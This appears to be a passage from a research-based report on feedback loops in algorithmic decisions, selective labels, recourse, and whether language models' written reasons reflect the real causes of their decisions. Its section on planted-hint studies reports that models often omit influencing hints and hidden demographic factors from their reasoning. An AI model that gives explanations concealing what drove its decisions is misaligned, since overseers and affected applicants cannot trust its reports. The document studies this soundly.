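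Which mistakes stay hidden depends on what the system allocates. A lender learns which of its loans went bad, but not which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. When the benefits agency checks an application needlessly, the inspector finds nothing wrong and that result goes into the data. The agency doesn't learn about the faulty applications it never checked. These missed cases matter, even if they may seem harmless to applicants, because someone would need them as evidence to show that the agency checks one group too often compared with another.

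Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues proved in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) that retraining on data from a rule's own decisions can fail to correct a bad rule if it applies a fixed cut-off to a predicted probability. Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. Its first model gives applicants from one town a 70% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses them all, although 90% would repay. The repayment data used to retrain the model then include nobody from that town. A model that would approve the town's applicants fits these data as well as one that would refuse them, so the lender has no reason to switch.

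Retraining can also make a model's errors worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an extreme case in which every applicant would repay. Say 90% are rural and 10% urban. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, which raises the urban score and lowers the rural score by the same amount. The best fit to the whole population is $\theta = 0$, at which the lender approves everyone. But if the lender starts with $\theta$ slightly above zero, it approves only urban applicants, observes that they all repay, and raises $\theta$ to its maximum at the next refit. The lender now rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would repay, and its records contain no defaults. A more flexible model could raise one score without lowering the other, but it would still have no data on rural applicants.

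An accuracy test on the lender's own records would not expose this, because the test data come from the same decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the core difficulty in judging whether an AI system would improve on the existing decision process. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a partial solution that relies on disagreement between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour gives some evidence of the strict judge's mistakes. The method does not help when all the judges agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model can only extrapolate to such cases, and that nobody can assess its accuracy on them.

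An organisation that replaces many officials with one model and one cut-off therefore loses a source of evidence. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, the data generally only narrow a system's accuracy and fairness down to a range. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that selected and unselected cases with the same recorded facts have similar outcomes, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. A fixed cut-off violates the second assumption because cases on the wrong side of it have no chance of selection.

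### Two districts with the same error rate

Feedback loops add to this problem. Suppose the benefits agency serves two districts, North and South, and 5% of the applications in each contain an error. Inspectors have so far found 12 errors in North and 8 in South, perhaps because they used to visit North more often. The agency now divides 200 checks a month between the districts and picks applications at random within each.

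If the agency divides the checks in proportion to past findings, North gets 120 and South gets 80. On average, the inspectors find 6 errors in North and 4 in South, which brings the totals to 18 and 12. The ratio is still 60 to 40, so the next month's checks are again 120 and 80. Further checks never correct the record, and a manager who compared the new findings with the old ones would conclude that the agency had been right about North.

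If the agency instead sends all 200 checks to the district with more findings, the inspectors find 10 errors in North and none in South. The totals become 22 for North and 8 for South, and a month later 32 and 8. North's share of the findings has risen from 60% to 80% in two months, although its applicants make no more errors than anyone else.

The agency could avoid the mistake by dividing findings by checks. Under the proportional rule, 6 out of 120 and 4 out of 80 are both 5%. Under the other rule, North's rate is again 5%, but South has no new checks, so the agency cannot calculate a new rate for it.

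A model trained on verdicts about individual applications makes this correction more or less automatically, because it also learns from the checks that found nothing. The proportional trap mainly affects systems that learn from counts of findings, such as some crime-prediction programs. But the correction also requires random checks within each district. If inspectors in South open only the 20 most suspicious files and find errors in 10, 50% is the error rate for those files, not for the district.

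### How far a small difference can grow

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the same kind of process as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area of a city. Each day in the model, the police draw a ball, patrol the area it represents and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of each colour eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the urn's starting balls. For the benefits agency, which starts with 12 and 8 findings, North's long-run share would follow a Beta(12, 8) distribution if the agency updated its record after every check. The average is 60%, and in about two runs out of three the share ends up between 49% and 71%. The steady ratio of 60 to 40 is therefore only an average, and luck in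 the early months can make a much more lopsided split permanent.

The result is more drastic when the crime rates differ even slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that if police discover a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second area. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them there.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and grows at its average pace, the second area's share reaches two thirds only after about 30,000 recorded crimes. Until then, chance matters more than the difference in crime. The process is faster when old records drop out, because they no longer slow changes in the ratio. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug crime in two parts of Oakland, where the correct share for the busier one was 56.7%. Each record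 had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending every patrol to the busier area.

They also simulated PredPol, a commercial self-learning program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. They refitted it every day on the previous 180 days of records. Its predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the true crime rates.

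Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because those records do not depend on where the police went. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives the second area 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. Errors that applicants report might help the benefits agency in a similar way. But this works only if people in both areas report equally often, and Ensign and colleagues note that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

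### Stable models and good models

In these examples, applicants and residents behave the same way whatever the model predicts. In practice, a prediction can change the outcome. A bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, or prediction error, on a case $Z$. A model is performatively stable if

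$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

This means that no other model fits the data produced by using $\theta_{PS}$ any better, so refitting returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

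Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same example applies to lending. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of borrowers, of whom 70% and 30% would repay if the bank treated them alike. The model predicts a repayment rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for the stronger group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the weaker one. Because the predictions affect interest rates, they also raise the stronger group's actual repayment rate by $0.2\,\theta$ and lower the weaker group's by the same amount.

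Repeated refitting settles at $\theta = 0.25$. The bank then predicts that 75% of the stronger group and 25% of the weaker group will repay, and exactly those shares do, so comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no error. Yet 30% of the weaker group would have repaid under equal treatment, so the model causes five extra defaults per 100 people in that group.

The optimal model is even harsher. It has $\theta = 1/3$ and predicts that 83% of one group and 17% of the other will repay, while 77% and 23% actually do. Its predictions are off by several points, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because widening the gap between the groups' repayment rates makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Stability and optimality in this sense are defined by prediction error, without regard to what happens to the borrowers.

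Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a stable model when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close. However, these results assume that the bank learns everyone's outcome. The case of the rural applicants shows that with selective labels, a single refit can produce a model as far from the stable one as the range of $\theta$ allows, even when predictions don't affect behaviour.

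### Loops that weaken or change direction

Some feedback loops work against the original prediction. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025) contrasts self-fulfilling credit scores with self-negating traffic forecasts, where drivers avoid a road because a jam is predicted there. Checks might have a similar effect if they make people more careful. If the error rate in North fell to 3%, its 120 checks would produce 3.6 findings a month on average, fewer than the 4 in South, and the record would slowly shift back. People in North would still have been checked more often.

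Evidence from a more realistic setting is mixed. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with the city's crime records. They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crime is densest, which they ran on both a short and a long crime history. Both discovered and reported crimes fed into later predictions.

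Police numbers became more unequal across neighbourhoods in every PredPol scenario. The same happened in 75% of the scenarios for hot spots policing with a short history and in 37.5% of those with a long one. But the gap between the average police share of Black and White neighbourhoods grew in only half of the PredPol scenarios and a quarter of the hot spots scenarios.

Whenever a racial gap narrowed, officers were moving away from the group that had received more attention at the start. If the movement continued, the gap would close and then reopen with the other group receiving more attention, and Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer simulation might show this. The direction of the shift also depended on the data. PredPol shifted police attention towards Black neighbourhoods when it was given records of aggravated assault, and in most scenarios towards White neighbourhoods when it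 was given records of all crimes. Earlier work on Oakland had found that such a system would concentrate police in minority and low-income areas.

PredPol was fairer and more accurate than hot spots policing on average over the 300 days, although its gaps tended to grow faster. So an agency cannot tell who a feedback loop will harm, or how soon, just from knowing that the loop exists. It would have to simulate its own system on its own data, and a short simulation could easily make the worse system look better.

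### Advice that expires

Retraining also makes it harder for individuals to get a better decision. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that savings of 3,000 would be enough. By the time the applicant has saved that much, the lender has refitted its model, and the required amount is equally likely to be anything between 2,500 and 3,500, so the advice fails half the time. Advice to save 3,400 would fail only one time in ten, but the applicant would have to save another 400.

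Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved a general trade-off between how much an applicant must change to follow advice and the risk that a model update makes the advice useless. They also derived a lower bound above zero on that risk. In their experiments, updates could invalidate the advice from leading methods of the time. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method that searches for advice that would still hold if the model shifted somewhat. Following this advice generally requires the applicant to change more.

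Models can shift because time has passed, or because the organisation has moved into a new region or corrected its data. For example, if one applicant gets a false record removed and the lender refits its model on the corrected data, the advice it gave another applicant may stop working.

Contesting a decision depends on the version of the model that made it, whereas recourse depends on the next version. In the earlier example, an applicant's file wrongly listed a second employer, which raised the score from 0.3 to 0.8, past the cut-off of 0.6. Suppose this happened in March and the agency kept only its June model, which gives 0.5 with the false record and 0.3 without it. Rerunning the case in June would not trigger a check either way, and the agency could sincerely conclude that the false record had made no difference.

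### Random checks and other remedies

An organisation can learn about its hidden errors by sometimes investigating cases its model would not select. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) tested this in a simulation of an insurer in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. Each claim had two characteristics with values between 0 and 1, and both had a true weight of 1 in the probability of fraud. The insurer initially believed the weights were 2 and 1, and updated this belief after each of 1,000 investigations.

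When the insurer always investigated the claims most likely to be fraudulent, it picked only claims with the maximum value on both characteristics. It could learn from those claims that the weights added up to 2, but not how to divide them. It therefore kept its initial belief that one weight was larger by 1, which leads to estimates of about 1.5 and 0.5. The model was wrong about other claims even though it was right about every claim investigated. When the insurer instead chose claims at random, with a higher chance for those that looked more suspicious, it learned the true weights. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works, and real data would rarely fit the assumed model so well.

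The US tax service, the IRS, has long audited a large random sample of tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS selects roughly 15,000 returns a year at random within income and tax-credit groups. It uses these audits, and not its ordinary ones, to train DIF, a scoring model that helps choose returns for ordinary audits. DIF is therefore not trained on its own selections, whereas the Dutch tax authority retrained its benefits model on files that the model had selected.

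Random audits are expensive and burden people who have done nothing wrong. To measure the cost, Henderson and colleagues replayed the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if the IRS could choose only 600 a year. The table shows four of the selection methods they compared. Their own method, "adaptive sampling", picks returns at random but favours risky ones, and keeps track of each return's chance of selection.

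| Way of choosing audits | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated underpayment | Spread of that error between runs | Audits with no real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted return only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| 10% random, the rest highest | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |

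Always choosing the highest predicted return recovered the most money, although the difference from the two mixed methods was within the margin of error. This is evidence against the idea that a system trained on its own selections must get stuck choosing the same kinds of cases. The model made enough mistakes, and tax returns changed enough from year to year, that it kept selecting varied cases by accident. Starting with two years of random audits also helped. But this method gave a badly distorted picture of taxpayers as a whole. Choosing 10% of audits at random cut the distortion by more than half, while adding about 11 audits a year, out of 600, that found little or nothing. Adaptive sampling removed almost all of the average distortion, but a single run could be far off.

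For a smaller organisation the figures are less favourable. If the benefits agency reserves 20 of its 200 monthly checks for random applications, it will find about one error a month with those 20, instead of perhaps ten. After a year it will have 240 random checks. Split evenly between North and South, they give each district's error rate to within about four percentage points. The agency still could not reliably tell a district with 5% errors from one with 8%.

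A system can limit the losses from exploration by concentrating on cases where information is scarcest or where getting it risks least. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits how far below the usual cut-off a decision-maker explores, and finds that this leads to smaller losses than unrestricted exploration, but the decision-maker still learns nothing about people far below the cut-off. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of how New York City could sort residents' complaints, proposes giving extra priority to neighbourhoods where the city has recently followed up few complaints, and following up some low-priority complaints at random. It also mentions guaranteed minimum service rates for low-income areas, which would protect residents even if the model never learned anything.

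Random checks are easier to explain than checks chosen by most models. "We picked your application by lottery" is a complete and true explanation, which most models' decisions don't have. Random selection may be less acceptable for loans or bail, where two people with identical records would get different decisions and a random approval can lead to a default or a new crime.

Reweighting needs no additional checks. Ensign and colleagues counteract the loop by discarding discovered crimes more often in heavily patrolled areas. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, they drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In their simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the true rates. An agency can also keep all its findings and divide each district's count by its share of checks, so that 6 findings from a district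 with 60% of the checks and 4 from one with 40% both become 10. But each finding from a district with 1% of the checks then counts as 100, so one chance finding can change the estimate a great deal, and a district with no checks has no findings to reweight.

Valdrighi and colleagues try to avoid the need for random approvals by training the model for the worst case. For each refused applicant, they estimate a range for the probability of repayment from similar applicants whom the lender approved. They then fit the model using an upper bound on the loss across that range. They tested this in a lending simulation based on US credit scores, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. Their method came closer than any other method tested to the model that a lender with complete data would reach. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly improved on training with only the latest approved applicants.

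The range depends on how sharply repayment can differ between similar applicants, and a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn this from the people it approved. Valdrighi and colleagues assume they know how large this difference can be in their main experiments. In a further experiment they estimate it, which requires approving a small group of applicants at random.

Finally, an organisation can pause retraining. A frozen model stops learning from its own selections, advice on how to get a favourable decision stays valid longer, and anyone can rerun an old decision. But freezing leaves existing errors in place, and conditions change. The models in *Scaling the Queue*, for example, failed on data from 2020 that the researchers had set aside. A compromise would be to retrain at fixed intervals, archive every version, and honour advice based on the previous version for about a year. A lender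 that did this would approve some people whom its new model would refuse, and their repayment records would supply some of the outcomes missing from its data.

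## Whether language models report the real grounds of their decisions

A lender needs a separate method, such as LIME or Shapley values, to explain a scoring model's output, but a language model can write an explanation along with its decision. The benefits agency could give a language model its rules and an application, and the model might recommend checking the file because the applicant had two employers but declared income from only one. An applicant can understand that reason and respond to it, but it may still mislead them if something else, such as their name or postcode, led to the recommendation.

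Recruitment companies already sell such systems. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, name LinkedIn, Indeed and the start-ups Mercor and Paradox, citing an Indeed press release and news reports. This is evidence that the products are on the market, but it doesn't show how often their output decides who gets an interview. Young and Matthews (2026) report in *EQUITRIAGE* that hospitals are piloting language models to support triage. In lending, language models are not standard as stand-alone credit models and usually predict less well from tabular data than established models, according to Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*.

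The models in these experiments had finished training and did not learn from the people they assessed, so feedback loops did not affect the results.

### Why the reasons can differ from the causes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. If it gives its decision first and its reasons afterwards, the written reasons cannot have caused the decision. The model's training data contain many plausible justifications, and nothing guarantees that the one it writes matches what caused the decision.

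Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but the model still computes the answer from the whole application, including the applicant's name. The name can therefore affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning, and it can also affect which arguments the model writes down. Sometimes the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models can keep writing out reasoning long after the answer is fixed.

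An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can be incomplete, omitting a factor that influenced the answer, or unsound, citing a factor that did not. Suppose the agency's model recommends a check because of the applicant's postcode and second employer, but tells the applicant only about the employer. This explanation is incomplete, and it would also be unsound if the postcode alone had led to the recommendation.

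### Testing explanations with planted hints

Researchers can test for such omissions by changing one thing in the input and, if the answer changes, checking whether the written reasoning mentions the change. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding cues to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that, on questions about social stereotypes, models often gave the stereotyped answer and justified it on other grounds.

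In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Their main result was that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% (reported in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

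Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with published weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and this rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are probably all a refused applicant would see.

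These percentages are less exact than they look because researchers must decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a more basic objection. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large computation, so a missing hint may only show that the explanation is incomplete. They tested three small models. When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts at a question, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks. They also replaced reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings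 this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of that reasoning had affected the answers.

The objection is a good reason not to call all such reasoning fabricated. It helps an applicant less, because the applicant receives one letter rather than sixteen, and the complaint may depend on the factor that letter leaves out.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure what explanations reveal. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model would decide in a similar case. They showed five other models a decision about one person and asked them to predict the decision about someone who differed in one or two recorded facts. The predictors did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

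$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30%.

The explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about its workings that an outsider could not guess.

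But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. In the income task, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when a protected characteristic (sex, race or age) did.

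An auditor can learn something from reading thousands of explanations that are right more often than chance, but a person who has been refused cannot tell whether the one explanation they received is misleading.

### Hiring experiments

Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés of IT workers and asked whether to offer each candidate an interview. They varied the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero.

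The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap in these commercial models, but it returned when the researchers instructed the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

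Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or sex. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and again found no mention of either. Some of those changes could be due to chance because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 10 to 11 points across all the résumés in that test.

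The experiment covered only two racial groups and two sexes and did not test age or disability. Most prompts had no detailed job description, and no employer acted on the answers.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its stated reasons. One language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. Software then produces two versions of each application that differ only in whether a given factor is present, and the model under test decides on both. The method reports a factor if the number of applications accepted only with it differs significantly from the number accepted only without it and if, in the cases where the decision changed, no more than 30% of the responses cite it as a reason.

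They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The effects they reported ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and those involving sex or race favoured women and minority groups. In the loan task, adding one sentence about religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals over 2,500 applications. Only 12.4% of the responses in the changed cases cited religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An applicant who checked the stated reason against the file would have found it accurate.

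Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant, and the method counts even that as a mention. A model could therefore write that ethnicity does not matter, decide differently because of it, and escape detection. The method also misses any factor that nobody proposes. When the researchers planted hidden biases in a model to test the method, it found 85% of them.

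Other studies show that the direction of gender bias can differ between tasks. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese résumés, and that instructions to be fair did not remove the effect. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and the male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher. The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" against "empathetic". When the wording was the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model which favours women for interviews will also favour them on pay.

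### Triage experiments

Young and Matthews tested five models on emergency triage, where a score from 1 to 5 determines how urgently a patient is seen. They used a Boston hospital's records to build 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and invented name. The two scores differed in 9.9% of pairs for the least sensitive model and 43.8% for the most sensitive. For Gemini-3-Flash, they differed in 11.7% of pairs, but repeating identical prompts changed only 0.4% of its scores, so chance explains few of these differences.

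DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent score to the female version about twice as often as to the male one. Nemotron-3-Super changed its scores the most, but gave the less urgent score to the female and male versions almost equally often. Comparing its average scores for men and women could therefore make it look fair, even though many patients would have received a different score under another name and sex.

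Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the number of changed scores in four of the five models and reduced agreement with the human triage scores in all five. Removing name, age and sex from the prompt worked much better for Gemini-3-Flash, reducing its rate of changed scores to 0.5%. Factors other than sex can also matter. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports medically unsupported differences by race, housing status and income in a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases.

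### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. At each layer, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in these activations, or change them and see how this affects the output.

Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction $\mathbf{u}$ that carries information about race. They did the same for sex. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation $\mathbf{v}$ to

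$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \bigl(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle - b\bigr)\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then has the same neutral value along that direction, and the rest of the activation stays as it was.

Neutralising the information about race brought the gaps in four open models below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had derived the direction from a different set of texts. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Because the intervention changed the decisions, it provided causal evidence that information about race had influenced them, which the written reasons did not provide.

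In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features people can try to interpret. In two small models they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the share of patients the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race, but none of their reasoning gave race as a factor. Switching the feature off reduced stereotypes when a model invented patients, but did not reliably help with realistic clinical notes.

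It can also be easy to read too much into evidence from inside a model. Tripathy and Buckmann gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names associated with Black or White applicants. Approval rates did not differ, but inside the model the two groups' activations moved further apart from layer to layer, and artificially adding that difference at a sensitive layer reversed nearly all decisions in one direction. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found internal differences between groups that tests of behaviour missed. Such differences suggest that a new prompt or further training might bring out a bias, and Tripathy and Buckmann produced one in both ways. But the differences do not show that any applicant in the original test was refused because of race.

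The most useful internal test for a person appealing a decision would be to rerun their application with the model's information about race neutralised. If the decision changed, that would be better evidence than any written reason. But the reviewer would need the original prompt, the exact version of the model and access to its activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. Someone would also have to suspect race already, because the test would not detect a wrong salary figure. Neutralising race can also slightly change decisions for other reasons, so one reversal would not be conclusive. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial difference to specific features even with a sparse autoencoder, so it is not yet possible to explain a single decision completely. A cruder test is to change the applicant's name and run the application several times, which requires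 only the ability to query the same version of the model.

### Acting on a stated reason

Applicants tend to treat a stated reason as advice, so if a letter says a document is missing, they send it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a similar test on small open models, using quiz questions mostly about films. The models chose one of several options and listed a fact as missing from the profile of an option they had rejected. In about a third of the cases where a model listed a specific fact, the profile already contained it. An applicant could spot an error like that by comparing the letter with the file. When the fact really was missing, supplying it changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one of three experiments, but not clearly in the other two.

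Even a true reason for a decision may be poor advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied fixed-rule systems in which a language model explains the decisions but does not make them. In one case, a family applied for public housing in the United States. Its assets were over the limit and it owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

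If $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the sets of facts that each suffice for a refusal, and $\Delta$ is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites, then acting on the explanation can succeed only if

$$\Delta \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models in seven rule systems, including food aid, public housing and student aid. For refusals with several grounds, the share of explanations that met this condition ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. Checking whether the stated reason was true identified the failed explanations no better than chance. Asking for every ground helped, but most of the reasoning models still failed in more than a fifth of cases with four or more independent grounds.

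When rules determine the decision, the agency can avoid the problem by having ordinary software list all the grounds and using the language model only to put them into words. This does not work when the language model makes the decision itself, because there is then no such list for the software to compute.

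## Experiments on human reviewers and on people who receive decisions

An organisation can have a person review each recommendation before acting on it, even if it cannot rely on the model's explanations or its own records to expose wrong decisions. Many laws require this review. Whether it helps depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and reviewers need to be better at this than one might expect.

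Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer overrides half of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones. This corrects 50 errors but creates 45 new ones, since 5% of 900 is 45. In general, if a share $e$ of the recommendations is wrong, and the reviewer overrides a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

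$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f.$$

If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. These figures treat all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. The number of overrides alone is therefore not enough to tell whether review is working.

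### Experts who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that showed this bias in radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

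No model produced these suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often or in less convincing ways. But the result is worrying for self-learning systems. If the inexperienced readers' ratings had become training data, about four in five of the labels for those 12 mammograms would have been wrong, and most would probably have matched the suggestion, so the system would have appeared to be right.

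Smaller-scale or less direct evidence also suggests that experience helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that training level had a strong protective effect in a simulation with only 20 radiology residents. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often, and that the problem grows when the output is harder to verify.

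Regulators have hoped that explanations would help reviewers notice a faulty model. In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

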